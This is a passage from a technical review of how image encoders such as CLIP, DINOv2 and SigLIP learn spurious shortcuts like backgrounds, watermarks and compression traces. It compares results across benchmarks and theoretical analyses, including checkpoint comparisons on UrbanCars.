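Their own Waterbirds results show how such a score can mislead. Ordinary fine-tuning of the CLIP ResNet-50 raised accuracy on landbirds on water from 44.9% to 77.1%, but the heatmap score for that group fell from 0.479 to 0.128. After fine-tuning, the score depended almost entirely on the kind of bird. It was similarly low for landbirds on land (0.098) and high for waterbirds on either background (0.929 and 0.885). The most likely explanation is that the "waterbird" heatmap covers the bird in nearly every image, in which case the low score is not evidence that the model relies on the water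 to classify landbirds.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection. A heatmap may show that a bird feeder contributes to the answer "hummingbird", but not whether the model would give that answer from the feeder alone. They therefore looked for photographs of the feeder without the bird.

#### Testing the object on its own

Neuhaus and colleagues found their candidates inside an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They wrote the network's score for class $k$ as a sum of separate contributions plus a constant:

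$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{const}$$

They chose the contributions by principal component analysis of the class's training images, so each one tends to pick out a different subset of those images, such as hummingbirds at feeders. One person then looked at ten contributions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. For 100 of these features, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that show the feature but not the class, such as feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and eucalyptus without koalas.

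For hummingbirds, their measure is the probability that a model gives a real hummingbird photograph a higher "hummingbird" score than a photograph of the feeder alone. A model that ignored the feeders would score close to 1. Averaged over the 100 classes, a ConvNeXt-L network trained only on the standard ImageNet labels scored 0.803. Pretraining on LAION-2B captions raised this to 0.879, and pretraining on the labels of the larger ImageNet-21k raised it to 0.910. So a model can learn these shortcuts without captions, and pretraining on captions reduced them less than pretraining on the larger set of labels did. ImageNet-21k has its own class for bird feeders, which may partly explain the difference.

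The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. Every photograph in the set had misled at least two of four ImageNet-trained models, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. The caption-trained network was trained further on ImageNet labels before the test and may have learned the shortcuts then. The results for pacifiers and can openers come from CLIP without that further training.

### Watermarks

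Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet uses it to recognise cartons. Li, Evtimov and colleagues discovered this (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022) and built ImageNet-W, a test set that measures it by overlaying a watermark on ImageNet photographs. The objects stay visible, so any change in a model's answers comes from the watermark.

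*Mark My Words* (2023) found that every ImageNet-trained network it examined was sensitive to Chinese watermarks, and that many classes besides cartons were affected, so captions are not the cause here either. They do not prevent the shortcut, though, because photographs of cartons in LAION often carry watermarks too. ImageNet and LAION both include the same sort of commercial photograph, and a watermark helps a model identify a carton whether or not the model can read it.

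*SwordBench* also uses the name ImageNet-W, but for a dataset that tests something else. It stamps each training photograph from ten classes with the English name of its class, such as "church", and then tests classifiers on photographs stamped with the wrong name. The classifiers are built on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Since the training photographs teach the connection between word and class, even a classifier built on DINOv2 can learn it as a visual pattern. A failure on this dataset therefore doesn't show that the encoder had learned to read.

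### Traces of the camera and the file format

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In 2025 Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues showed that image encoders record how a photograph was taken and processed, including the camera model and the amount of JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and found that these traces correlate with what the pictures show. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

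Their test for processing traces compares two versions of the same classification task. The classifier labels a test image by finding the most similar training images. In one version, images of the correct class have the same JPEG settings as the test image and all others have different settings. The other version reverses this. The effect of the traces is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{correct class matches}}-A_{\text{other classes match}}\right|$$

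An encoder that ignored compression would have a difference of zero.

To show that correlations in the training data cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues assigned a JPEG setting to each ImageNet class and varied how often the class's training images used it. Networks trained with stronger correlations relied more on compression, and strong correlations also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. They then trained small CLIP models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned LAION images. The sets differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with image topic, and the set with the strongest correlation again produced the most sensitive model, so models can learn this shortcut from captions as well as from labels.

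Encoders trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, are less sensitive, though not immune. Part of their advantage may come from the image alterations used in their training. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a label-supervised ResNet-50 with DINOv2's alterations (blurring, changing colours and converting to grey), its sensitivity fell by a large factor, and its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

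For an already trained model, the researchers fitted a single linear layer on top of the frozen embeddings to keep a second classifier from detecting the JPEG settings. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces, without lowering general accuracy. A heatmap would have been unlikely to reveal the problem, because compression affects the whole image.

### Searching the embedding itself

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched CLIP's embeddings without a list of suspects. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from 30,000. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as clip art or a particular colour. The contribution of direction $j$ to the similarity $y$ between an image and a class prompt is approximately

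$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the amount of that direction in the embedding. For each class, they measured the usual size of every contribution on correct images. They then looked for images of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to the class, and flagged any direction that contributed far more than usual, by three standard deviations or so.

After manual inspection, this gave more than 220 failure cases. Some came from visual shortcuts and some from words in the picture. Others came from ambiguous class names rather than shortcuts in the image. Examples are "crane" and "Egyptian cat", which may match things that are Egyptian but not cats.

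Dreyer and colleagues also compared CLIP's text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings. The prompts were less affected by spurious visual features but did much worse on ambiguous names and written words. Their choice of test cases may have contributed to both results. They found the 220 cases by looking for errors made with text prompts, which biases the comparison against the prompts. They then added 50 known visual shortcuts from Neuhaus and colleagues, who had searched using ImageNet-trained networks, and this biases the comparison on visual shortcuts against linear classifiers trained on ImageNet.

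Their medical example does include the second step of a search. In a skin cancer classifier built on a CLIP model for skin images, one of the most influential directions represented a red tint, which counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random changes along the red direction, the same test lowered accuracy on melanomas by only about five percentage points.

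### Chat models built on these encoders

Chat models that process pictures with a language-supervised encoder might inherit its shortcuts, and the clearest evidence comes from written words. All the LLaVA chat models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the same OpenAI encoder, a ViT-L/14 that scores 33.9% on their photographs when used alone. LLaVA 1.6 scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 58.0% with 13 billion and 84.9% with 34 billion. The weakness carries over, but a better language model can overcome much of it, so the encoder's output must still contain information about the object. In a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one brought no clear improvement. Among the commercial models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1% and GPT-4o 96.8%.

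*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers shortcuts based on accompanying objects. It presents 124 multiple-choice questions about real photographs in which something suggests a wrong answer, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the errors that seemed to have a spurious cause, which left 194 questions. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. A question stayed in the set if at least one of three chat models did 30 points worse on the pictures with the feature than on those without it.

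All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original photographs. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, compared with 82.7% on randomly chosen questions from the same sources. These figures are weak evidence of how often chat models rely on shortcuts, because the set consists of GPT-4o's errors and so has the same kind of bias as ImageNet-A and CounterAnimal.

The generated pictures are better evidence, since GPT-4o had not been tested on them when the original questions were chosen. On those with the misleading feature, o3 scored 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37.4%, compared with 85.5% and 78.8% on the random questions. But the random questions may be easier, and the natural comparison would be with the generated pictures that lack the feature. Some questions also got into the set partly by chance. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the feature has about a one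 in nine chance of a 30-point difference on ten pictures of each kind, and a question could qualify through any of three models.

SpuriVerse shows that chat models make errors of this kind, but it doesn't test their encoders separately, so it doesn't show that the errors come from the encoders. The language model could also have learned from text that umbrellas go with rain.

A warning in the prompt about spurious features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the questions had a larger effect, raising its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original photographs with shortcuts it had not been trained on. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The most obvious answer is nearly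 always wrong in the fine-tuning data, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would be a new shortcut.

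## Separating the effect of captions from the effect of training data

OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while most ImageNet-trained classifiers lose about 12. CLIP differs from these classifiers in more than its use of captions. It learned from over 300 times as many images, from a much wider range of sources and with a different loss, and it classifies with prompts instead of a trained output layer. Comparing a CLIP model with an ImageNet model therefore can't show which difference matters. The same limitation applies to comparisons on CounterAnimal, where the two kinds of model did about equally well once prompts and general accuracy were taken into account.

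A fair test trains two models on the same images, one with captions and one without. A few groups have done this, but they measured general accuracy and robustness, not worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA.

### The same images with captions or with labels

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where the images came from, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness relative to ImageNet models. The test sets included ImageNet-V2, sketches, artworks and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles against random backgrounds.

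For their main experiment, they traced 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. This text contained the name of the ImageNet class for 94% of the images. They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on the images and this text, and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder on the images and their labels.

Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, so the captions added no effective robustness. They also lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 48.7% for the classifier to 31.5% for the CLIP model. Replacing the Flickr text with "A photo of a {label}" raised CLIP's accuracy to 50.5% without making it more robust. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder also improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

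Another experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become more robust, but removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues first trained an image encoder on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one class, and trained the encoder further with those names as labels.

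| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Each model keeps about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. This shows that a model can be robust without a text encoder and without most of the information in the captions. The labels still came from captions, however, so the experiment doesn't show that language is useless. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help indirectly, by letting people assemble a varied training set without labelling it by hand.

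They found little support for the other candidates, which left only the source of the images. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Image-only models trained on ImageNet with contrastive and related losses were hardly more robust than ordinary classifiers.

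*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reached a compatible result by altering the captions. One experiment replaced every letter according to a fixed cipher, and another reduced each caption to "An image of a" followed by its nouns and adjectives. Some changes affected accuracy, but none changed effective robustness. The text encoder was also insensitive to word order. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

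These experiments leave much unresolved about spurious correlations. The test sets change many things at once, and even ObjectNet changes the viewpoint along with the background. Two models can lie on the same line while relying on different shortcuts. Flickr text is also a poor example of a caption. One photograph of a rocking chair is titled "Silent Rocker" and has a description about somebody's mother leaving the building. If captions help by describing what an object looks like, text like this would help little.

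### Captions compared with images alone

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) studied caption quality directly. It compared CLIP with SimCLR, which uses nearly the same loss but matches an image to an altered copy of itself instead of to a caption. Both models had a ResNet-50 encoder and were trained on the same images with the same alterations.

The first dataset was COCO, which has about 120,000 photographs with five captions each. Annotators had instructions to describe the important parts of the scene. Santurkar and colleagues fitted linear probes to the frozen embeddings and tested them on COCO's objects and on 12 other tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars and pets.

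| Training on COCO | COCO objects (%) | Average of 12 other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR, images alone | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| CLIP, one fixed caption per image | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, a random choice of the five captions | 89.8 | 61.3 |

Training with one caption per image improved on training with images alone by only 1.5 points, but the gain was larger when the model saw several captions for each image. A further test suggests that natural language wasn't the main reason captions helped. CLIP averaged 59.2% on the other tasks when it was trained on captions generated from COCO's object labels, which named every labelled object with consistent words. This was better than its average with one human caption per image, and 12 points better than that of a network trained on the labels in the usual way. Since the labels and the generated captions contained the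 same information, much of the 12-point gap probably comes from the difference in loss function. Leaving some objects out of the captions lowered CLIP's average to 57.7%, and also varying the objects' names lowered it to 56.6%.

CLIP performed worse than SimCLR, which trains on images alone, when they had fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions (a cleaned set of web images) or 500,000 from YFCC. With more data, SimCLR stopped improving and CLIP overtook it. One COCO image-caption pair helped CLIP about as much as two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. After a captioning model rewrote the text for 100,000 images from each of the two weaker datasets, CLIP learned as well from them as from COCO. Descriptive captions evidently make embeddings more useful in general. However, these tasks don't separate objects from their usual surroundings, so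 part of the benefit could come from embeddings that record backgrounds better.

#### A comparison on ten million images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, repeated this kind of comparison on 10 million web images from DataComp. They trained a CLIP model and a DINO model, which learns from images alone, with the same ViT-B/16 architecture and the same number of passes over the data. These are the accuracies of linear probes:

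| Test | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 is almost identical with and without captions, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' result. But captions made it much easier to tell one kind of bird or car from another. The bird result is relevant to Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds in that dataset from CUB images. It suggests that captions can strengthen the core feature, the bird itself. However, CUB images show birds in their natural surroundings, which a probe may also use to identify the species.

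Liu, Zhang and colleagues also looked for pairs of images whose similarity was above 0.8 under one model and below 0.5 under the other. CLIP tended to match pictures with the same type of object or the same written words, while DINO matched pictures with similar colours and styles. They also built a chat model on each encoder, and the one with CLIP scored 47.5% on questions that require reading, compared with 40.0% for the one with DINO. This is some of the best evidence that captions change which features an encoder emphasises. It also fits the typographic attacks, since written words can mislead a classifier more easily when its encoder records them well.

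### The same probe on encoders trained without captions

Group-balanced probes work well on CLIP embeddings, but this is evidence that captions help only if the probes work less well on other encoders. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to compare many encoders. For a ResNet-50, it compared random starting weights with ImageNet pretraining, using either category labels or one of three image-only methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). Labels gave the best results, with the image-only methods close behind. That comparison did not include CLIP, so it provides no direct evidence about captions.

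Their results for frozen encoders can be compared with the CLIP results from *Project-Probe-Aggregate*. On Waterbirds, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 73.2% with CLIP's ResNet-50. It reached 94% with a ConvNeXt Large trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k) and 89.7% with CLIP ViT-L/14. Training on captions looks worse in both comparisons, but much of the gap between the ResNets comes from the choice of probe, since a better probe reached 86.8% with CLIP's ResNet-50.

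Label-trained encoders also have an unfair advantage on Waterbirds. ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird species as classes, so Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of an encoder's features. On CelebA, where that advantage disappears, the best frozen encoder in their study reached 88.3%, the same as group DRO on CLIP ViT-L/14. A probe can therefore recover the core feature from an embedding learned without captions.

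Octadion and colleagues fitted the same five kinds of classifier to frozen embeddings from a CLIP ViT-B/32, a DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a label-trained ViT-B/16 and an ordinary ResNet-50. They let the classifiers return more than one label when unsure, and set the threshold so that the returned labels would include the right one for 90% of images. With an ordinary probe, the lowest result for any encoder and dataset appears to be CLIP on Waterbirds, where the returned labels included the right one for about 51% of images in the worst group but 89% of all images.

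DFR raised that 51% to 85% on the same CLIP embeddings, so most of the failure came from the probe's weights rather than from information missing from the embeddings. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because the models' patch sizes differ. A ViT-B/32's patches have four times the area of a ViT-B/16's, so it may represent a small bird in less detail.

Details of image preparation can matter more than the choice of encoder. *$A^2$* (2026) reports Waterbirds results for DINOv2, which was trained without captions. With a small DINOv2 model, worst-group accuracy was 32.4% when the classifier used random crops and 78.7% when it used centre crops. The largest model reached 94.9% with centre crops. The birds in Waterbirds tend to be near the centre of the image, so a centre crop removes background and keeps the bird. The choice of crop can therefore make a caption-free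 encoder appear much better or much worse than CLIP.

Models trained on captions also differ in how much they rely on the background. CLIPpy, a variant of CLIP designed by Ranasinghe and colleagues, relied on it less than OpenAI's model did, although it was trained on only 12 million image-caption pairs.

### Three theories with opposite conclusions

Theoretical analyses can hold the data exactly fixed, but they simplify it. Three analyses of contrastive training use very similar models of an image, with one core feature and one spurious feature. One concludes that captions protect against shortcuts, and the other two conclude that they don't.

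#### When "waterbird" and "water" get the same embedding

In the model of Setlur and colleagues, each caption names either the bird or the background. The best text encoder maps "waterbird" and "water" to the same embedding, $(1,1)$, and "landbird" and "land" to $(1,-1)$. The image feature $x_r$ is the class (+1 or −1) plus noise of standard deviation σ, and $x_c$ is +1 for water and −1 for land.

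A worked example shows what this does to the image embedding. With σ = 2 and an illustrative angle θ = 0.2, its two coordinates are

$$\phi_1=0.438\,x_r-0.199\,x_c,\qquad \phi_2=0.089\,x_r+0.980\,x_c$$

The two class prompts differ only in their second coordinate, so the prediction is the sign of $\phi_2$, which weights the background 11 times as heavily as the bird. For a waterbird on land, $x_c=-1$, and the prediction is right only if $x_r$ exceeds 11. Since $x_r$ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, this happens about once in four million images.

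A probe can still undo the mixture:

$$0.980\,\phi_1+0.199\,\phi_2=0.447\,x_r$$

The theorem is therefore compatible with good group-balanced probes, but only because the model's embedding has two dimensions for two features. With a single dimension, the embedding would encode only $\phi_2$, and no probe could recover the bird. A real CLIP embedding has hundreds of dimensions but has to represent far more features than it has dimensions.

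The example exaggerates the failure. With this noise and a nearly perfect correlation, the matrices in the proof give an angle of about 0.42, which makes accuracy on waterbirds on land about 2%. The noise is also too high for CLIP. With σ = 2, even a perfect probe would classify only 69% of images correctly, whereas group DRO reached 93% on Waterbirds. A perfect probe would reach 93% with a σ of about 0.7, and the same calculation then gives the class prompts an accuracy of about 25% on conflicting images. This is close to the 25.7% that Zhang and Ré measured for ViT-L/14 but far below the 59.4% that Setlur and colleagues measured in their own experiments.

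#### When the background is stronger than the object

The other two analyses let a caption describe both the object and its background. They differ in the strength μ of the background, meaning its average size when that of the core feature is 1. Xue and colleagues set μ to 1. Wang and colleagues assume a stronger background and prove that the error on conflicting images is then at least about

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}\right)$$

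where $p$ is the probability that the two features agree in training, σ and $\sigma_{spu}$ are the standard deviations of the core and spurious features, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 1, μ = 2, $\sigma_{spu}$ = 0.5 and $p$ close to 1. The numerator is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 and the denominator is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. Since Φ(−0.4) is 0.34, the model errs on at least 66% of the conflicting images.

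This bound is cautious. In the shared model, the score for a class is $(1+\sigma^2)$ times the core feature plus $\mu(2p-1)$ times the spurious one, and one can compute the accuracy on conflicting images from that directly. With the other values unchanged, it depends on μ as follows:

| Strength of the background (μ) | Accuracy on conflicting images (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 19 |

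Accuracy falls below chance once the background is about 1.4 times as strong as the object. It isn't obvious how to measure this strength in a photograph, but it must vary with the object's size. The errors on small objects in COVAR are at least consistent with Wang and colleagues' theory.

#### When captions describe how objects vary

Xue and colleagues compare their result for contrastive training with training on labels. With σ = 1, contrastive training classifies at least 81% of all test images correctly when the background no longer predicts the class, and no model could exceed 85%. It classifies 69% of the conflicting images correctly. Training on labels classifies at most two thirds of all images and one third of the conflicting ones correctly, according to an earlier theorem about networks with more parameters than training examples.

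If captions never mention a cow's colour or shape, accuracy on conflicting images falls from 69% to about 50%. In the theory, describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference, because it doesn't help the model distinguish one cow from another.

Xue and colleagues' other mechanism, in which captions in one class correct a false association in another, works only under demanding conditions. Suppose the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and the same features appear at a third of their strength in pictures of other classes. They use these values to show that label training fails, with an accuracy of at most 60%. With the same values, their formula requires about 3,600 classes for contrastive training to succeed, even if captions mention every feature. With 20,000 classes, captions would have to mention each incidental feature about 18% of the time. A web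 dataset may well have that many kinds of object, but its captions rarely list what is in the background.

#### How the assumptions fit together

The theories of Setlur and colleagues and of Xue and colleagues look quite different but give nearly the same result in one case. In Xue and colleagues' theory, a prompt for "cow" gives the core and spurious features weights of $1+\sigma^2$ and $2p-1$, while a prompt for "grass" gives them weights of about $2p-1$ and 1. If captions stop describing how cows vary, the first weight for "cow" drops to 1. When $p$ is also near 1, all four weights are close to 1 and the two prompts have practically the same effect, which matches Setlur and colleagues' result that the text embeddings coincide.

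| Assumption | Xue and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Setlur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a caption describes | Object and background, in detail | Object and background, in detail | Object or background, by name only |
| Background compared with object | Equally strong | Stronger | Equally strong, but free of noise |
| Prompts for class and background | Different | Different | Identical |
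| Accuracy on conflicting images | Above chance | Below chance | Below chance |

Captions help if they describe the variation among objects and the background isn't too strong. Web captions often don't describe this variation, and the background may be too strong in pictures of small or distant objects.

The theories also seem to conflict about probes, but both can be right because they concern different kinds of probes. Xue and colleagues argue that zero-shot classification is essential, because fitting a linear classifier brings back the weaknesses of training on labels. In the model of Setlur and colleagues, a probe succeeds where prompts fail. On CelebA, prompts did better than ordinary probes but worse than group-balanced ones.

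### Experiments with coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on ColoredCOCO, which shows objects from nine classes on plain coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class have that class's own colour, and the rest have various others. In the test images, the background has a colour that belonged to one of the other eight classes. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, with CLIP's contrastive loss and one of two captions:

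- "a photo of {object}"
- "a photo of {object} in {colour} background"

For comparison, a small classifier was added to the same image encoders, and both were fine-tuned on labels. Neither caption made the models meaningfully more robust than this ordinary fine-tuning did. Naming the background didn't teach the model to ignore it. The result held when an idealised text encoder replaced the original, so weaknesses in the text encoder don't explain the failure.

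This result counts against the idea that mentioning the background in a caption is enough for the model to separate it from the object. It doesn't contradict Xue and colleagues, whose theory also predicts little benefit here, because neither caption describes how one object differs from another of its class and nine classes are far too few for the other mechanism. The experiment starts from encoders already trained on 400 million captions, so it tests captions during fine-tuning, not during the original training.

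Xue and colleagues ran a similar experiment with captions that do include such detail. They trained models to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the images in each class had a background in that class's colour, blue or red. Each simulated caption gave either the exact digit or only its class, and either the exact shade of the background or only its colour. Contrastive training beat training on labels when most captions gave the exact digit, but lost its advantage when few did. Giving the exact shade made hardly any difference.

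Xue and colleagues found the same pattern with real captions from COCO and Conceptual Captions. At equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained contrastively were more robust on six ImageNet variants than models trained on labels, and replacing the captions with bare labels removed some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues had found no such benefit with Flickr text, which describes pictures less well. But the experiments also differ in that Xue and colleagues trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. Its absolute accuracy on the variants was about the same with captions as with labels.

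## Choosing a checkpoint by size, training data and resolution

Most people who use CLIP can't train their own model, so they pick a released checkpoint, often the largest they can run or the one with the best ImageNet accuracy. Neither size nor ImageNet accuracy reliably predicts worst-group accuracy. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 checkpoints, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, from the open-source library OpenCLIP. Three had ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% but scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars, a test with two spurious features. Training data predicted the scores better than model size did. The evidence for some of the more specific conclusions is limited.

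### The UrbanCars test

Li and colleagues made UrbanCars by pasting a car into the middle of a scene and a smaller object to its right. The car, scene and object can each be urban (such as a sedan, an alley and a stop sign) or country (such as a pickup, a forest road and a cow). This gives eight groups, and the test set has equally many images of each.

The dataset also has a training set, in which background and object each match the car 95% of the time. Zero-shot classifiers don't use it, but results from trained networks provide a comparison. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% after ordinary training and 94.1% with the best repair method. The best of the 194 checkpoints scored 86.4% with no training on the task.

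Sarridis and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of a {subtype} car", with "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. But the country class also includes many SUVs and vans, which none of these words describe, and an Aston Martin convertible. A checkpoint may classify a minivan as "compact" regardless of the background. For CelebA, they listed other hair colours, along with "brunette" and "bald", instead of using the awkward phrase "not blond".

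### What correlates with a high score

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the same checkpoints. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The number of patches depends only on the other two image properties, since an image of width $r$ cut into patches of width $p$ has $(r/p)^2$ patches.

| Property of the checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
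|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Number of patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Sarridis and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that model size stops mattering once a task has several spurious features. When they repeated the test with the 80 ImageNet prompt templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. They mark a correlation of 0.19 as statistically significant in the table above. Dataset size remained the better predictor, with its correlation rising from 0.41 to 0.49.

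The 194 checkpoints are also not independent, because many share a dataset or a training recipe, and OpenCLIP lists some weights under two names. It also lists 14 ViT-B/32 models trained on very small datasets, and some of these models recognise almost nothing. They combine little data with large patches and low scores, so they strengthen both correlations but help little in choosing among the models worth considering.

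### How precise the scores are

The UrbanCars scores of single checkpoints are multiples of 0.8 points, which is what groups of 125 images would produce. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) gives the size of the test set as 1,000 images, and an eighth of that is 125. The few scores that fall between the steps, such as 70.0%, are probably averages over several checkpoints. The standard error of a group accuracy $a$ is then

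$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{125}}$$

or 4.5 points at an accuracy of 50% and 3.1 points at 86%. A difference of less than about ten points between two checkpoints in the middle of the ranking could easily be chance.

Taking the lowest of eight noisy accuracies also biases the result downwards. If a checkpoint's true accuracy were 80% in every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 75%.

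### Larger models

To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of checkpoints that differ only in the size of the vision transformer. These are the five with three or more sizes and LAION-2B or SigLIP 2 training, or MetaCLIP and CLIPA recipes at the standard resolution:

| Training recipe and resolution | Sizes | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B, 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
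| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B, 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI, 256 | B, L, gopt | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI, 384 | B, L, gopt | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |

Averaged over all 26 possible pairs within the 11 sets, the larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The ImageNet gain is dependable, since 25 of the 26 pairs improved. On UrbanCars, 12 pairs improved and 13 got worse, so the average loss is unreliable. The UrbanCars differences have a standard deviation of about 24 points, which would give the average a standard error of nearly five points even if the 26 pairs were independent. Because the pairs overlap, the average is even less certain.

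The average change also differs between model families. The nine SigLIP and SigLIP 2 pairs lost a mean of 14.9 points, while the other 17 pairs gained a mean of 1.5. In all five comparisons between a SigLIP model of size B and one of size L, the larger model did worse by 10 to 48 points, which sampling error can't explain. But the best checkpoint in the study is also a SigLIP model, with an image encoder larger than L, so the results don't show that small SigLIP models are safer.

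As on Waterbirds, a preference for one class could lower the worst-group score without any greater reliance on the background. Li and colleagues proposed a measure that helps to separate the two. They average accuracy over both kinds of car, then compute how far it falls when only the background conflicts, when only the object conflicts, and when both do. A general preference for one answer largely cancels out. Sarridis and colleagues don't report these gaps, but they do report how size and data correlate with accuracy in each kind of group:

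| Groups | Model size | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They infer that larger models get better at exploiting context. They may be right, but if that were the main effect, the last correlation for model size should be negative, and it is slightly positive. The second and third rows show a more striking contrast, with a conflicting background hardly weakening the advantage of larger models and a conflicting object halving it.

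### Smaller patches and higher resolution

The car in an UrbanCars image is about half as wide as the picture, or 112 pixels at the standard resolution of 224. That is seven patches of 16 pixels but only three and a half of 32, so smaller patches might let the encoder record more of the car. Seven pairs of ViT-B models allow a comparison:

| Training data | 16-pixel patches (%) | 32-pixel patches (%) | Change |
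|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 51.2 | 29.6 | −21.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2 | 54.4 | −16.8 |
| LAION-400M | 66.4 | 52.0 | −14.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2 | 70.4 | +9.2 |
| LAION-2B | 67.2 | 66.0 | −1.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8 | 69.2 | −1.6 |
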